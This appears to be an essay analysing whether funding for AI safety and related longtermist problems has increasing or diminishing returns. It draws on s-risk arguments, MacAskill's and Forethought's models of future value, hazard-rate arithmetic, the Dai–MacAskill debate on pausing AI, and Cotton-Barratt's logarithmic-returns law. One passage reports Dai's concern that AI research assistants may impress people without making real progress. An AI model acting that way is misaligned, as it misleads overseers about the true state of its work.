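Some failures could be much worse than extinction. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the common term *s-risks* for risks of astronomical amounts of suffering. Writers who give priority to preventing suffering worry that partly successful work on AI safety could increase these risks. An AI system whose goals had nothing to do with people might have little reason to keep conscious beings in existence. A system with almost human values might create enormous numbers of conscious beings and, because of one mistake by its designers, make their lives terrible. If so, the worst outcomes would come from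 nearly succeeding, and safety work that turned a complete failure into a near success would do harm.

This argument rests on a thought experiment, and an indifferent system might also cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing other goals. But the argument shows that F could fall as effort rises, which the threshold argument assumes cannot happen.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) assigned numbers to a future worse than extinction. His unit of value is one year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure.

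| Future | Value | Probability without a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable: as many people for as long, most in unremitting pain | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

He considered a donation that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the probabilities of the other three futures in proportion. The donation raises expected value by about a billion units, nearly all of it from the long happy future, which is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. If the two were equally likely, their contributions would cancel, and the same donation would add only about a million units.

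Pettigrew's main conclusion is that someone who is risk-averse enough may judge preventing extinction to be worse than hastening it. Preventing extinction adds a small chance of a long miserable future and a larger chance of a long happy one, but a risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, so the small chance of misery can matter more. He expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind the calculation, and he does not say whether they should.

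The result is of limited use for judging AI safety because it assumes that preventing extinction raises the probability of every surviving future by the same proportion. Safety work could also make bad surviving futures more or less likely relative to good ones. Pettigrew suggests that most people in the miserable future might be slaves of a small oligarchy. Research that makes AI systems obey whoever owns them could make such a future more likely, while work that stops a small group from using AI to seize power would make it less likely. Two programmes that reduce the chance of extinction equally could therefore differ greatly in value.

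How much these differences matter depends on how bad the worst futures could be. Forethought argues that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, because making a hellish future ten times larger seems to make it about ten times as bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate one moral view that limits how good a future can be but not how bad. They assign a value of 1 to the best feasible future, 0.8 to a very pleasant society confined to the solar system, 0 to extinction and −10,000 to the worst feasible future. On those numbers, cutting the probability of the worst future by 1 in 12,500 is worth as much as replacing certain extinction with the pleasant society.

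In unpublished work, MacAskill estimates a much smaller asymmetry: allowing for uncertainty about which moral view is right, bads such as suffering should count for about 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. He also expects people to create bads less often than they miss opportunities to create goods, and thinks that s-risks are hard to reduce. He therefore suspects that making good futures better usually deserves higher priority, but he is far from certain. On his estimate, some failures could still be several times as bad as a comparable success is good, so a funder who accepts it cannot treat all failures as equal to extinction.

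### When partial safety has partial value

F could also rise with effort if an incomplete solution saves part of what a full solution would save. Forethought points out that groups with different values may divide the resources of the future among themselves. If one group uses its share extremely well and the others waste theirs, the future can have anywhere from almost none to almost all of its possible value, depending on the size of that share. Similarly, AI systems that take control might leave humanity 1% of all resources, or 30%, if they retain some concern for people or find it worthwhile to bargain with them.

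The value of a small share of the universe depends on the moral view. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion happy and free people, in which nature flourishes and there is very little suffering. They value it at 0.8 on a view with a low ceiling on value, and at 0.0001 on a view where value keeps growing with resources. Suppose an AI system took the rest of the universe and left people to build this society in the solar system. Someone with the first view would count that as most of a success, while someone with the second would barely distinguish it from extinction. These two people could therefore disagree about whether a partial solution is worth the resources it would take, even if they agreed on every prediction about AI.

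Under the earlier belief that the threshold D is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $20 billion, the return curve is a straight line if all failures are worth zero and success is worth 100 points. If a failure is instead worth 40 points times x/D, the fraction of the necessary work that people completed, the expected value is 5x + 2x × ln(20/x), where x is in billions of dollars and ln is the natural logarithm. If near misses are worse than extinction, a failure might be worth minus 40 points times the same fraction, and the expected value is 5x − 2x × ln(20/x). The figures in parentheses show what the latest $5 billion added.

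| Total spent | All failures equal | Partial safety has partial value | Near misses worse than extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 25 (+25) | 39 (+39) | 11 (+11) |
| $10 billion | 50 (+25) | 64 (+25) | 36 (+25) |
| $15 billion | 75 (+25) | 84 (+20) | 66 (+30) |
| $20 billion | 100 (+25) | 100 (+16) | 100 (+34) |

With the same belief about the threshold, returns are constant if all failures are equally bad, diminishing if partial safety has value, and increasing if near misses are worse than extinction. I invented the 40-point figure, but any other positive figure would bend the curves in the same directions.

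The near-miss curve also falls at the start. The first $0.6 billion lowers expected value by about 1.2 points because it makes near misses worse on average before it makes success likely enough to compensate. A funder who believed this would have a reason to either raise the full sum or give nothing. The funder could also pay for work that makes failures less bad, such as finding out which mistakes in an AI system's goals would lead to suffering and designing the system so that its likely errors are harmless. This work has value even if the full sum is never raised.

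If everyone knows where the threshold is, partial value makes the jump smaller but doesn't remove it. With the same 40 points, expected value rises steadily to 40 as spending approaches D, then jumps to 100. The last part of the work is still worth far more than any earlier part of the same size. The incentive to finish the work disappears only if partial value is large or the threshold's position is quite uncertain.

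### How different successes could be

Maxipok also depends on successes being roughly equal in value, and MacAskill argues that they may differ more than anything else a funder could influence. He estimates roughly an 80% chance that we survive this century without an existential catastrophe, and that the future, if we do survive, will be about 10% as good as the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best. Removing all remaining risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as eliminating existential risk.

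These figures compare the value of solving each problem completely, so they don't show the marginal value of money spent on either. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his position is that futures in which humanity survives are hard to improve. He claims only that improving them is in the same range of priority as preventing catastrophe.

The low estimate for surviving futures needs its own defence, because a rich and peaceful society seems close to the best we could hope for. Moorhouse and MacAskill start by pointing out that slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments were normal in most past societies, and that people at the time often did not see that they were wrong. A future society might make similarly serious errors in how it treats digital minds, divides up space or understands wellbeing, and everyone living in it could still be satisfied.

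In one toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a single low factor is enough to ruin an otherwise excellent future. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth about 0.48.

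The model's result depends heavily on the number of factors, which nobody knows. The average future is worth 3% of the maximum with five factors, 0.1% with ten and about one-millionth with twenty. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth so little that work on quality would be astronomically more important than work on survival, even if progress were extremely difficult. It also objects that factors between 0 and 1 exclude futures of negative value, which are easy to imagine. This is a serious objection for funders because they cannot use a model without negative futures to identify when survival itself would be bad.

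Moorhouse and MacAskill also have an argument that does not need the toy model. They call a moral view *fussy* if it counts only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and *easygoing* if it counts a wide range. They then go through the main types of view:

- If value grows in proportion to resources, a near-best future has to use almost everything within reach, and use it in almost exactly the best way.
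- If there is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably so small that value is again roughly proportional to resources.
- If there is a low ceiling on the good that humanity can add, and a separate limit on the bad, a star system's worth of suffering can spoil a civilisation that fills the universe.
- If the view subtracts bads from goods before applying a low ceiling, many futures come close to the best. But a million galaxies of misery balanced by a million galaxies of happiness would become a mostly great future as soon as someone added one pleasant solar system.

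They conclude that easygoing views are possible but not very plausible. Their survey of these views is more persuasive than the toy model, although it covers only views that can assign numbers to every future. A low score also doesn't mean that life in that future is bleak. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future worth 0.00001 of the best sounds barren, but could be better than the present world without any of its suffering.

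This is a problem for the threshold argument. Failures look equally bad if value grows in proportion to resources, because even a galaxy is then worth almost nothing compared with all the resources available. But most successes then look almost worthless too, including a happy civilisation that stays in its own galaxy. If value has a low ceiling, most successes are no longer almost worthless, but some failures are nearly as good as success. Anyone who thinks that all failures are about equally bad and all successes about equally good has to explain why the future would end up close to one extreme or the other.

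In a reply to a critic, Bostrom suggested, as an explanation, that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time as people learned more about what is valuable and acted on it. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets the rest escape. But Forethought objects that the outcome would still depend on who held power. An immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it to keep his present aims.

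A related defence is that the best use of resources is perhaps a thousand times better than almost any other, so a future that doesn't aim at it is nearly worthless by comparison. Forethought is undecided about whether such a gap exists. Even if it does, a group that aims at the best use might control a tenth or half of all resources, and the future would then have a tenth or half of the best possible value.

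If most surviving futures are far from the best, the return curve could rise a second time at a higher level of spending. Suppose that avoiding catastrophe is worth 10 points and takes a sum equally likely to be anywhere up to $20 billion. Reaching the best future is worth another 90 points and takes a total equally likely to be anywhere between $20 billion and $100 billion. Each additional $1 billion then adds half a point of expected value up to $20 billion, and about 1.1 points after that. Returns more than double at $20 billion, but someone who looked only at catastrophe would think they had ended there.

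However, it is doubtful that quality arrives in one large step. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw the line for a mostly great future at 50% of the value of the best one, but write that there is "nothing magical" about that line. Going from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%. If people with good values are on course to control 10% of all resources and further work brings this to 11%, value rises by a tenth without crossing any threshold. A narrow target produces a step only if a future that comes close to it is worth little more than one that misses widely.

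Spending on AI safety may also do little to change quality, since much of it goes to preventing loss of control. In that case S stays the same as spending rises, and a low S lowers the whole curve without changing where it bends. A funder who accepts MacAskill's 10% should then value safety work at a tenth of what it would be worth if survival guaranteed the best future, but has no new reason to expect increasing returns.

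### When value depends on how long civilisation lasts

The arguments above treat success as a single event, but another argument for increasing returns measures value by how long humanity survives. If the hazard rate is a constant r per year, humanity can expect to last 1/r years. Halving the rate from 0.2% to 0.1% extends this from 500 years to 1,000. Halving it again adds 1,000 years, and a third halving adds 2,000. If each halving costs about the same, later spending on safety is worth far more than earlier spending. A donor could not then conclude that a small gift must be valuable because a huge global programme would be. However, returns that increase so steeply would be unusual.

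The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how much effort each halving takes. Suppose x units of effort reduce the hazard rate to r₀/(1 + x), where r₀ is the rate with no effort. Expected duration is then (1 + x)/r₀, which rises linearly with x. The first halving of the rate takes one unit of effort, the second takes two more and the third takes four more, so the increase in effort exactly offsets the increase in benefit.

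Another possibility is that each unit halves the risk from AI but does nothing about other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If a is the annual AI risk at the start and b is the annual risk from everything else, expected duration is

1 / (b + a × 2^(−x)).

This is a logistic curve, the same S-curve that described the chance of success in Yudkowsky's argument. Its ceiling is 1/b years, because even perfect AI safety leaves the other risks in place. The table compares expected durations in years for a total starting risk of 0.2% a year. In the last column, 0.18% of that risk comes from AI and 0.02% from other sources.

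| Units of effort | Hazard falls as r₀/(1 + x) | Each unit halves all risk | Each unit halves AI risk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,000 (+500) | 1,000 (+500) | 909 (+409) |
| 2 | 1,500 (+500) | 2,000 (+1,000) | 1,538 (+629) |
| 3 | 2,000 (+500) | 4,000 (+2,000) | 2,353 (+815) |
| 4 | 2,500 (+500) | 8,000 (+4,000) | 3,200 (+847) |
| 5 | 3,000 (+500) | 16,000 (+8,000) | 3,902 (+702) |
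| 6 | 3,500 (+500) | 32,000 (+16,000) | 4,384 (+482) |

If each halving of the total risk takes the same amount of resources, durations follow the third column. In the last column, returns increase only while the risk from AI is greater than all other risks combined, which here means until the AI risk has fallen to 0.02% a year. If AI accounted for less than half of the total risk at the start, returns would diminish from the first unit. A funder who gives less weight to each later year has the same kind of ceiling even if there are no other dangers, because a discount rate enters the formula in the same place as b.

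Diminishing returns from money to effort weaken the argument further. If AI risk is proportional to 1/m^k, where m is the total budget, expected duration as a share of its ceiling is m^k / (m^k + a/b). This has the same form as the earlier formula for the chance of success at a given budget, so returns to money can again increase only if k is greater than 1, meaning that doubling the budget more than halves the risk from AI. No one has measured whether it does, and the condition is hard to meet in a field that funds its best projects first.

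The argument also depends on cuts in the hazard rate being permanent, but most grants pay for work that reduces risk for a few years or decades. Suppose the risk is r per century and each century humanity survives is worth one unit. A programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and does not affect the risk in later centuries. It raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, and surviving is worth 1/r units, counting this century and all that follow. The gain is therefore f units, so the value rises in direct proportion to the fraction of this century's risk removed. Removing all of it is worth one century of civilisation, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%, and removing half is worth half a century.

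This helps to explain a surprising claim by the philosopher David Thorstad. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he argues that, across a range of assumptions, people who think existential risk is high should place a lower value on reducing it, because high risk in later centuries means that whatever we save now will probably not last. In the simple model above, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a century if the risk is 1% per century, but only a twentieth of a century if it is 20%.

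Pessimists can reply with the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad considers this the most promising reply but doubts that the hypothesis is true. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) suggests that the arguments for it that do not appeal to AI are too weak. One that does appeal to AI is that safe and very capable AI systems could help people control the other dangers. If so, the future secured by making AI safe would be very valuable, but its expected value would again be the chance of getting through the dangerous period multiplied by a fixed value.

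If the dangerous period eventually ends, repeatedly halving the hazard rate has diminishing returns. Suppose the period lasts 100 years. A hazard rate of 0.2% a year gives an 82% chance of getting through it, 0.1% gives 90% and 0.05% gives 95%. The first halving adds about nine percentage points and the second about five. In the constant-hazard case, the second halving was worth twice as much as the first only because the danger never ended.

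Others question whether long-run risk is as high as Thorstad's argument needs. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, notes that even if the risk is constant, it might be much lower than the 0.1% a year associated with the economist Nicholas Stern. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should average the expected durations they imply, 1,000 and 10,000 years, which gives 5,500 years. A constant risk of about 0.018% a year implies the same duration, and this is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

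Averaging over uncertainty about background risk can restore some of the increasing returns. Suppose AI adds a risk of 0.05% a year to a background risk that is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%. With the higher background risk, halving the AI risk adds 133 years to the expected length of the future, and halving it again adds 89. With the lower one, the gains are 1,190 and 1,587 years. The average gain rises from 662 years to 838, so returns increase on average even though they diminish in one of the two cases. This happens because the safer worlds, where returns keep increasing for longer, have more weight in the average. Uncertainty about where a threshold lies, by contrast, tends to flatten the return curve.

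## When several problems must all be solved

In the threshold argument, AI safety is a single problem. Another argument for increasing returns applies if a good future requires solving several separate problems. The chance of success is then the product of the chances of solving each one, and that product can have increasing returns to resources even when each factor has diminishing returns.

The argument comes from an exchange about pausing AI development, so the resource is time rather than money. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urged the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, to address problems besides the risk of AI takeover. These included the welfare of AI systems, AI-driven persuasion, coups by people who control AI, and the governance of space. Wei Dai, a former cryptography researcher who writes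 about AI risk, replied in the discussion of the piece that at least one of these problems is probably too hard to solve without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. Protecting AI systems' welfare may require an understanding of consciousness. The economics of advanced AI may concentrate power in ways nobody can prevent. Defending people against AI persuasion may require a theory of how philosophy itself makes progress.

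MacAskill asked whether Dai thought short pauses do very little. Dai said his warning didn't depend on the shape of the curve, but he gave three reasons why the curve might be convex. The first was that humanity may have to solve all the problems to reach a near-best future, which is what success means here.

### Four problems and a longer pause

Dai compared the function f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with its fourth power. He gave no units, but x can stand for years of pause. Then f is the chance of solving one problem. It is 50% without a pause, and each decade of pause halves the chance that the problem remains unsolved. The fourth power is the chance of solving all four such problems if they are independent. The figures in parentheses show how many percentage points the latest decade added.

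| Length of pause | One problem | Four problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% (+25) | 32% (+25) |
| 20 years | 87.5% (+12.5) | 59% (+27) |
| 30 years | 94% (+6) | 77% (+19) |
| 40 years | 97% (+3) | 88% (+11) |

With one problem, each decade adds half as much as the one before. With four, an additional year adds 1.7 points at the start, 2.9 points after ten years, and 1.4 points after thirty. Progress on one problem matters only if people also solve the other three. The chance that they do rises from 12.5% at the start to 42% after ten years, which at first outweighs the diminishing returns on each problem.

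To find where the increase ends, let q be the chance that any one of N problems remains unsolved, and let q fall at a constant proportional rate k. The chance of success is (1 − q)^N. Its slope is N × k × q × (1 − q)^(N−1), and the slope itself changes at the rate

N × k² × q × (1 − q)^(N−2) × (Nq − 1).

Everything before the last bracket is positive, so returns increase while Nq, the average number of problems left unsolved, is greater than 1, and diminish after that. At the turning point, q is 1/N and the chance of success is (1 − 1/N)^N. This is 25% for two problems, 32% for four and 35% for ten, and it approaches 37% as the number grows. Returns therefore diminish once the chance of success is above about 37%, however many problems there are.

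With four problems, Dai's formula gives increasing returns for only the first ten years of a pause. With two, returns diminish from the start, because each problem already has a 50% chance of being solved. Ten problems fit his warning better. The chance of solving all ten is 0.1% without a pause, 6% after ten years, 26% after twenty and 52% after thirty, so the third decade adds almost five times as much as the first. The case for a long pause therefore depends heavily on how many separate problems there are and how likely people are to solve each one without a pause.

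Dai's second reason was human intelligence enhancement. If a pause lasts long enough for people with enhanced intelligence to grow up and become researchers, each new cohort could greatly speed up the work. If research on the four problems doubles in speed after 20 years, the third decade adds 29 points instead of 19, slightly more than the second. With a single problem, no speed-up could make the third decade worth more than the second, because the second adds 12.5 points and leaves only 12.5 to gain. Enhancement therefore produces lasting convexity only if most of the work is still undone when the new researchers arrive.

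The third reason was that humanity might at some point understand its situation well enough to choose a near-optimal policy, such as continuing the pause until the overall risk is acceptable. The last bit of progress before that point would be extremely valuable because it would secure all the time that people needed afterwards. As with other threshold arguments, uncertainty about where the threshold lies weakens this one. The argument could also favour short pauses if humanity is only a year or two away from such an understanding.

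### MacAskill's case for diminishing returns to time

MacAskill supports slowing AI development, and especially pausing it when AI reaches human level. He preferred to ask how much expected value extra time would bring, and objected to asking whether people can solve the problems or reduce them to an acceptable level. He considered extending a "software-only intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress in which AI systems improve AI software without needing more computer chips. He argued that the value of extending this period is at most logarithmic, so going from six months to a year is worth at least as much as going from one decade to two. The shorter extension is the better target because it is far easier to achieve.

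He gave several reasons. Most problems, especially research problems, seem to have returns of this kind. The value of solving a problem has an upper limit, so the curve must eventually flatten faster than a logarithm. Short pauses also make people less likely to be taken by surprise and more likely to reach what he calls viatopia, a state of the world from which humanity is well placed to find its way to an excellent future. He saw no reason to expect convexity when people are so uncertain about the problems' difficulty.

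The upper limit is a weak reason because it only restricts the far end of the curve. Dai's product also has an upper limit, yet it is convex for ten years. The reference to viatopia relies on nearly the same mechanism as Dai's threshold of understanding. MacAskill expects a short pause to trigger that mechanism, while Dai thinks it may take much longer.

Uncertainty about difficulty is a much better reason. In Dai's formula, even a single problem gains about eight times as much from extending a pause from one decade to two as from extending it from six months to a year. This is because the formula assumes that progress takes decades. Convexity can't be the cause, since the curve for one problem is concave. Suppose instead that four problems still start with a 50% chance each, but the time needed to halve the chance of failure is equally likely to be one year, ten years or a hundred years,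 and is the same for all four. The first year of a pause then adds 9 points to the chance of success, the whole first decade adds 40 and the second decade adds 10. Returns diminish strongly even though people still have to solve all four problems. Dai's conclusion therefore requires some confidence that the problems are slow to solve as well as numerous.

MacAskill also described ways to make progress without more time. People could do the tedious work of training AI systems to help with these problems, so that the help arrives months earlier. They could persuade decision-makers to take the results seriously, or start with the easiest precautions against AI-enabled coups, such as agreeing that AI systems must obey the law and checking them for hidden loyalties. Dai thought that relying on AI systems to do this research could backfire badly, because only people can judge whether work on these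 problems is any good, and AI systems may find it easier to impress people than to make real progress. He also doubted that leaders could, or should, trust the results.

### What carries over from time to money

Researchers on every problem can use the same year of pause, but a dollar spent on one problem can't be spent on the others. Suppose $10 billion spent on a problem has the same effect as a decade did in Dai's formula. With four problems and an even split, raising the chance of success from 6% to 32% takes $40 billion. Returns still increase until the chance reaches 32%, but getting there costs four times as much as it would if the same money could serve all four problems.

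Money has increasing returns only if it goes to all the problems. A funder who spends the entire $40 billion on one of them raises its chance of being solved from 50% to 97%, but the chance of solving the other three is still one in eight. Overall success rises from 6% to 12%, and each billion adds less than the one before. If AI safety budgets pay for work on alignment while other people are responsible for AI welfare or the concentration of power, the chance of solving those other problems multiplies the safety curve by a constant, which lowers the value of safety spending but doesn't give it increasing returns.

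This also qualifies the rule that funders should concentrate money when returns increase. That rule applies to fields whose values add together. When the chances of success multiply, a funder should concentrate on the whole set of problems but spread money within it, giving most to the problem least likely to be solved. Suppose one problem has a 90% chance of being solved and another has a 20% chance, and money cuts the chance of failure at the same proportional rate in both. The next dollar then does 36 times as much good on the second problem.

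Spreading money this way may be hard in practice. MacAskill wrote that the newer areas have few organisations and fellowships like those that make it easy to start working on AI safety. He expected most people to wait until those areas were more developed. A sudden increase in funding would therefore go mainly to the problem that already has the most support.

Funders also can't get years of pause just by paying for them. Michael Dickens, another participant in the discussion, said a pause would need groundwork, including an international agreement, clearly defined limits, and ways to enforce them, such as tracking AI chips. Spending on this groundwork might have its own threshold, since an agreement that leaves out a leading developer may give researchers little extra time.

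### Survival multiplied by quality

Two straight lines can also multiply into a convex curve. Suppose x units of resources raise the chance of survival to p + ax and the average value of surviving futures to v + bx. Expected value, the product of the two, is then

pv + (av + bp)x + abx².

If a and b are both positive, the last term makes the curve convex everywhere, because better survival prospects make improvements in quality worth more, and vice versa. If a measure improves survival but makes surviving futures worse, as the authoritarian world government does in Forethought's example, b is negative and the curve is concave.

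The philosopher Toby Ord gave an example in the same discussion. Suppose there is a 90% chance that AI takes over, and a 90% chance that, if it doesn't, humanity wastes most of the future's value anyway. The chance of a near-best future is then 1%. Completely solving either problem raises it to 10%. Halving the chance of failure on both, which Ord thought would probably be easier, raises it to 30.25%. If each unit of resources removes the same amount of both risks, the first half of the work adds about 29 percentage points and the second half adds about 70.

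MacAskill replied that he had in mind someone who expects a 90% chance of takeover but only a 50% loss of value from everything else. Expected value is then 5% of the best possible value. Eliminating takeover risk raises it to 50%, and halving both losses raises it to 41%. He still favoured working on both, because halving two losses is probably easier than eliminating one.

The effect is much smaller for people who are optimistic about survival. MacAskill estimates 80% for survival and 10% for quality. If both rise linearly to 100% as resources are spent, the first half of the resources raises expected value from 8% to 49.5%, and the second half raises it to 100%. The second half adds only about a fifth more than the first because survival has little room to improve.

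Diminishing returns within each factor can remove the convexity. If survival and quality both start at zero and grow with the square root of money, their product grows in proportion to money. If they start at 10% each, as in Ord's example, and still grow with the square root of money, their product is concave from the first dollar. Multiplying the factors also creates no convexity if safety spending improves only survival, because quality then stays constant.

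### How separate the problems are

Dai's calculation assumes that the four problems are independent and that each needs its own solution, and both assumptions affect the result. The table uses his formula for each problem but changes how the problems relate to each other.

| Assumption | No pause | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | Returns increase for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four needed, independent | 6% | 32% | 59% | 77% | 10 years |
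| Even chance that all four stand or fall together | 28% | 53% | 73% | 86% | Never |
| One advance solves three of the four | 25% | 56% | 77% | 88% | Never |
| Any three of the four are enough | 31% | 74% | 92% | 98% | Never |

Correlation is likely because the same circumstances affect every problem. A government that takes AI welfare seriously may also take the concentration of power seriously, and a world with competent institutions is more likely to handle both. If either all four problems were solved or none were, the chance of success would equal the chance of solving one, and returns would diminish throughout. In Dai's example, a 50% chance that the problems are linked in this way is enough to remove the increasing returns. Correlation also raises the initial chance of solving all four, so a funder who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate that chance and misjudge how returns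 change with spending.

A shared solution has a similar effect. Many people who expect superintelligent AI think that alignment is the only problem humanity must solve itself, because aligned AI would then solve the rest. Ord named this as one of the assumptions that could justify working only on takeover risk. A commenter, RobertM, made the related argument that humans will almost certainly no longer be in control once superintelligence exists, so most other work matters only if it helps produce a friendly one. On these views, N is close to one and the argument from several problems is weak.

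Dai is less hopeful about delegating the other problems to AI, but he has suggested a partial version. When another participant asked him how to spend $1 billion on AI labour if there were no pause, he answered that good strategic advice might be more important than good philosophy, since a funder could ask an AI that gave such advice what else to do with the money. He added the usual doubts about how people would verify its answers. A single trustworthy adviser would raise the chance of solving each problem, so money spent on it would help with all of them, as time does.

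Order matters too, but it affects returns to time and returns to money differently. If researchers cannot start on one problem until they have finished another, returns to time increase for longer, because an early year can at most complete the first step. Funders waste less money if they work through the problems one by one. Suppose each problem starts with no chance of being solved, and every $10 billion spent on it has a 50% chance of solving it. A funder who divides $40 billion equally among four problems in advance has a 6% chance of solving them all. A funder who spends the same amount on one problem at a time, moving on when researchers solve it, has a 30% chance. Returns increase until spending reaches $80 billion for the first funder and about $43 billion for the second. The saving depends on recognising when a problem is solved, which may be impossible for the philosophical problems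 Dai had in mind. If some problems can safely wait until after dangerous AI arrives, they can be left out of the calculation for present budgets.

The argument is weaker when one solution can substitute for another, because success then doesn't require all of them. Strong democratic institutions might prevent a coup even if nobody finds a technical way to make AI systems refuse to assist one. Research and political influence may also partly substitute for each other.

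An unsolved problem might also destroy only part of the future's value. If each one removes a fraction L of the remaining value, the expected value is (1 − Lq)^N, and returns increase only while N × L × q is greater than 1. In Dai's example, people would expect two of the four problems to remain unsolved without a pause, so returns can increase only if each unsolved problem destroys more than half of the remaining value. If each destroyed 30%, the expected value without a pause would be 52% of the maximum, and each additional year of pause would add less than the year before.

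## The case for logarithmic returns to research

In the argument from several problems, the chances of solving each one are multiplied together because a good future needs every solution. In many research fields, each solved problem is useful by itself, so the benefits add up instead. Cotton-Barratt (2015) predicted in *Part 4: The law of logarithmic returns* that the total benefit in such a field grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. He called this a law only in the sense of a good first approximation, like Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

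His earlier model gave the same curve for a single problem of unknown difficulty, but that curve described what people believed before they started work. The law for whole fields describes what researchers achieve as they solve one problem after another.

### From a list of problems to a logarithm

Cotton-Barratt assumes that a field contains many one-off problems whose difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. He also assumes that hard problems are about as valuable as easy ones, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the next best.

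Suppose a field has 20 problems that take 1 to 10 weeks each, 20 that take 10 to 100 weeks, and 20 that take 100 to 1,000 weeks. Solving the second group takes about ten times as much work as solving the first and yields about the same benefit. If researchers start with the easiest problems, each tenfold increase in total effort adds about the same benefit, and each doubling adds a smaller but also roughly constant benefit.

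One of his examples has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes one unit of effort, and each problem after that takes 5% more than the one before, so the hardest takes 125 units. The table extends this example to more levels of effort and shows how many problems are solved at each, with the gain from the latest doubling in parentheses.

| Total effort | Easiest problems first | Equal effort on every problem |
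|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 (+9) | 0 |
| 100 | 36 (+11) | 1 (+1) |
| 200 | 49 (+13) | 16 (+15) |
| 400 | 62 (+13) | 33 (+17) |
| 800 | 76 (+14) | 51 (+18) |
| 1,600 | 90 (+14) | 73 (+22) |

When researchers take the easiest problems first, they solve 13 or 14 more with each doubling of effort from 100 units onwards. Earlier doublings add fewer because every problem takes at least one unit, and the doubling after 1,600 units adds fewer because only ten problems are left by then.

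If researchers can't tell which problems are easy, they may have to work on all of them at once. They then solve nothing with the first 99 units and 16 problems with the next 101. This field has increasing returns at the start, even though all the problems are equally valuable and no set-up work is needed.

Later on, returns to equal effort diminish more slowly than logarithmic returns would. Cotton-Barratt found that the marginal value fell by a factor of only about 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, whereas a logarithm implies a factor of 2. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubted that this difference matters much in practice. The difference arises because researchers in the model concentrate on fewer and fewer problems, while in most real fields the number of open questions grows as people do more work.

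Researchers who know both the benefit and the difficulty of each problem would start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. If difficulties vary much more widely than benefits, these ratios are also spread over several orders of magnitude, and the same argument applies. Searching through plans can also give logarithmic returns. If each step of a plan has ten possible continuations, looking one step further ahead takes ten times as much work. If every extra step improves the plan by the same amount, each tenfold increase in work brings the same gain.

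Under other assumptions, returns diminish more slowly. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* models funding opportunities with a power law, in which the amount that funders can spend at a cost-effectiveness of at least q is proportional to q^(−α). If funders take the best opportunities first, marginal value is proportional to total spending raised to the power −1/α. Halving the minimum acceptable cost-effectiveness doubles the amount they can spend if α is 1, which gives logarithmic returns, and quadruples it if α is 2.

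| α | Marginal value after a tenfold rise in total spending |
|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10% of its original level |
| 2 (square root) | 32% |
| 2.67 (Open Philanthropy's figure for GiveWell) | 42% |

Cotton-Barratt replied that he still found the logarithm a natural model for how hard it is to find important breakthroughs. He thought the power law might better describe opportunities to fund research, because there could be a lot of mediocre research to pay for, especially once a funder advertises. These are different steps between money and value, so both models could be right. Open Philanthropy has said, citing his model, that it tends to treat returns to its grantmaking as logarithmic by default.

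A logarithm also can't describe the first dollar spent, because marginal value would grow without limit as total spending approached zero. Anyone who uses the law has to decide at what level of spending it begins to apply.

### What a tenfold rise in spending does

If the total expected benefit is k × B × ln(z) plus a constant, its slope is

marginal value = k × B / z.

In this formula, B is the benefit of a solution, or the scale of the problem, z is the total spent so far, and k is tractability, or how easy it is to make progress on the problem. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, derived the formula from his model of single problems. He then noticed that it matched the informal practice of judging causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness.

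The formula also gives tractability a numerical meaning. If the probability of finding a solution by the time total spending reaches y is p, then k = p / ln(y/z). Suppose the world has spent $1 billion on AI safety and has a 50% chance of success by the time it has spent $100 billion. Then k is 0.5/4.6, or about 0.11. The next $10 million adds 0.11 percentage points to the chance of success. Once total spending reaches $10 billion, another $10 million adds only 0.011 points.

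Raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion adds 25 points, an average of 2.8 per billion. That is about a quarter of the initial marginal value and 2.6 times the final one. A funder who plans to expand a field tenfold and values every added dollar at the initial marginal value will therefore overestimate the benefit about fourfold.

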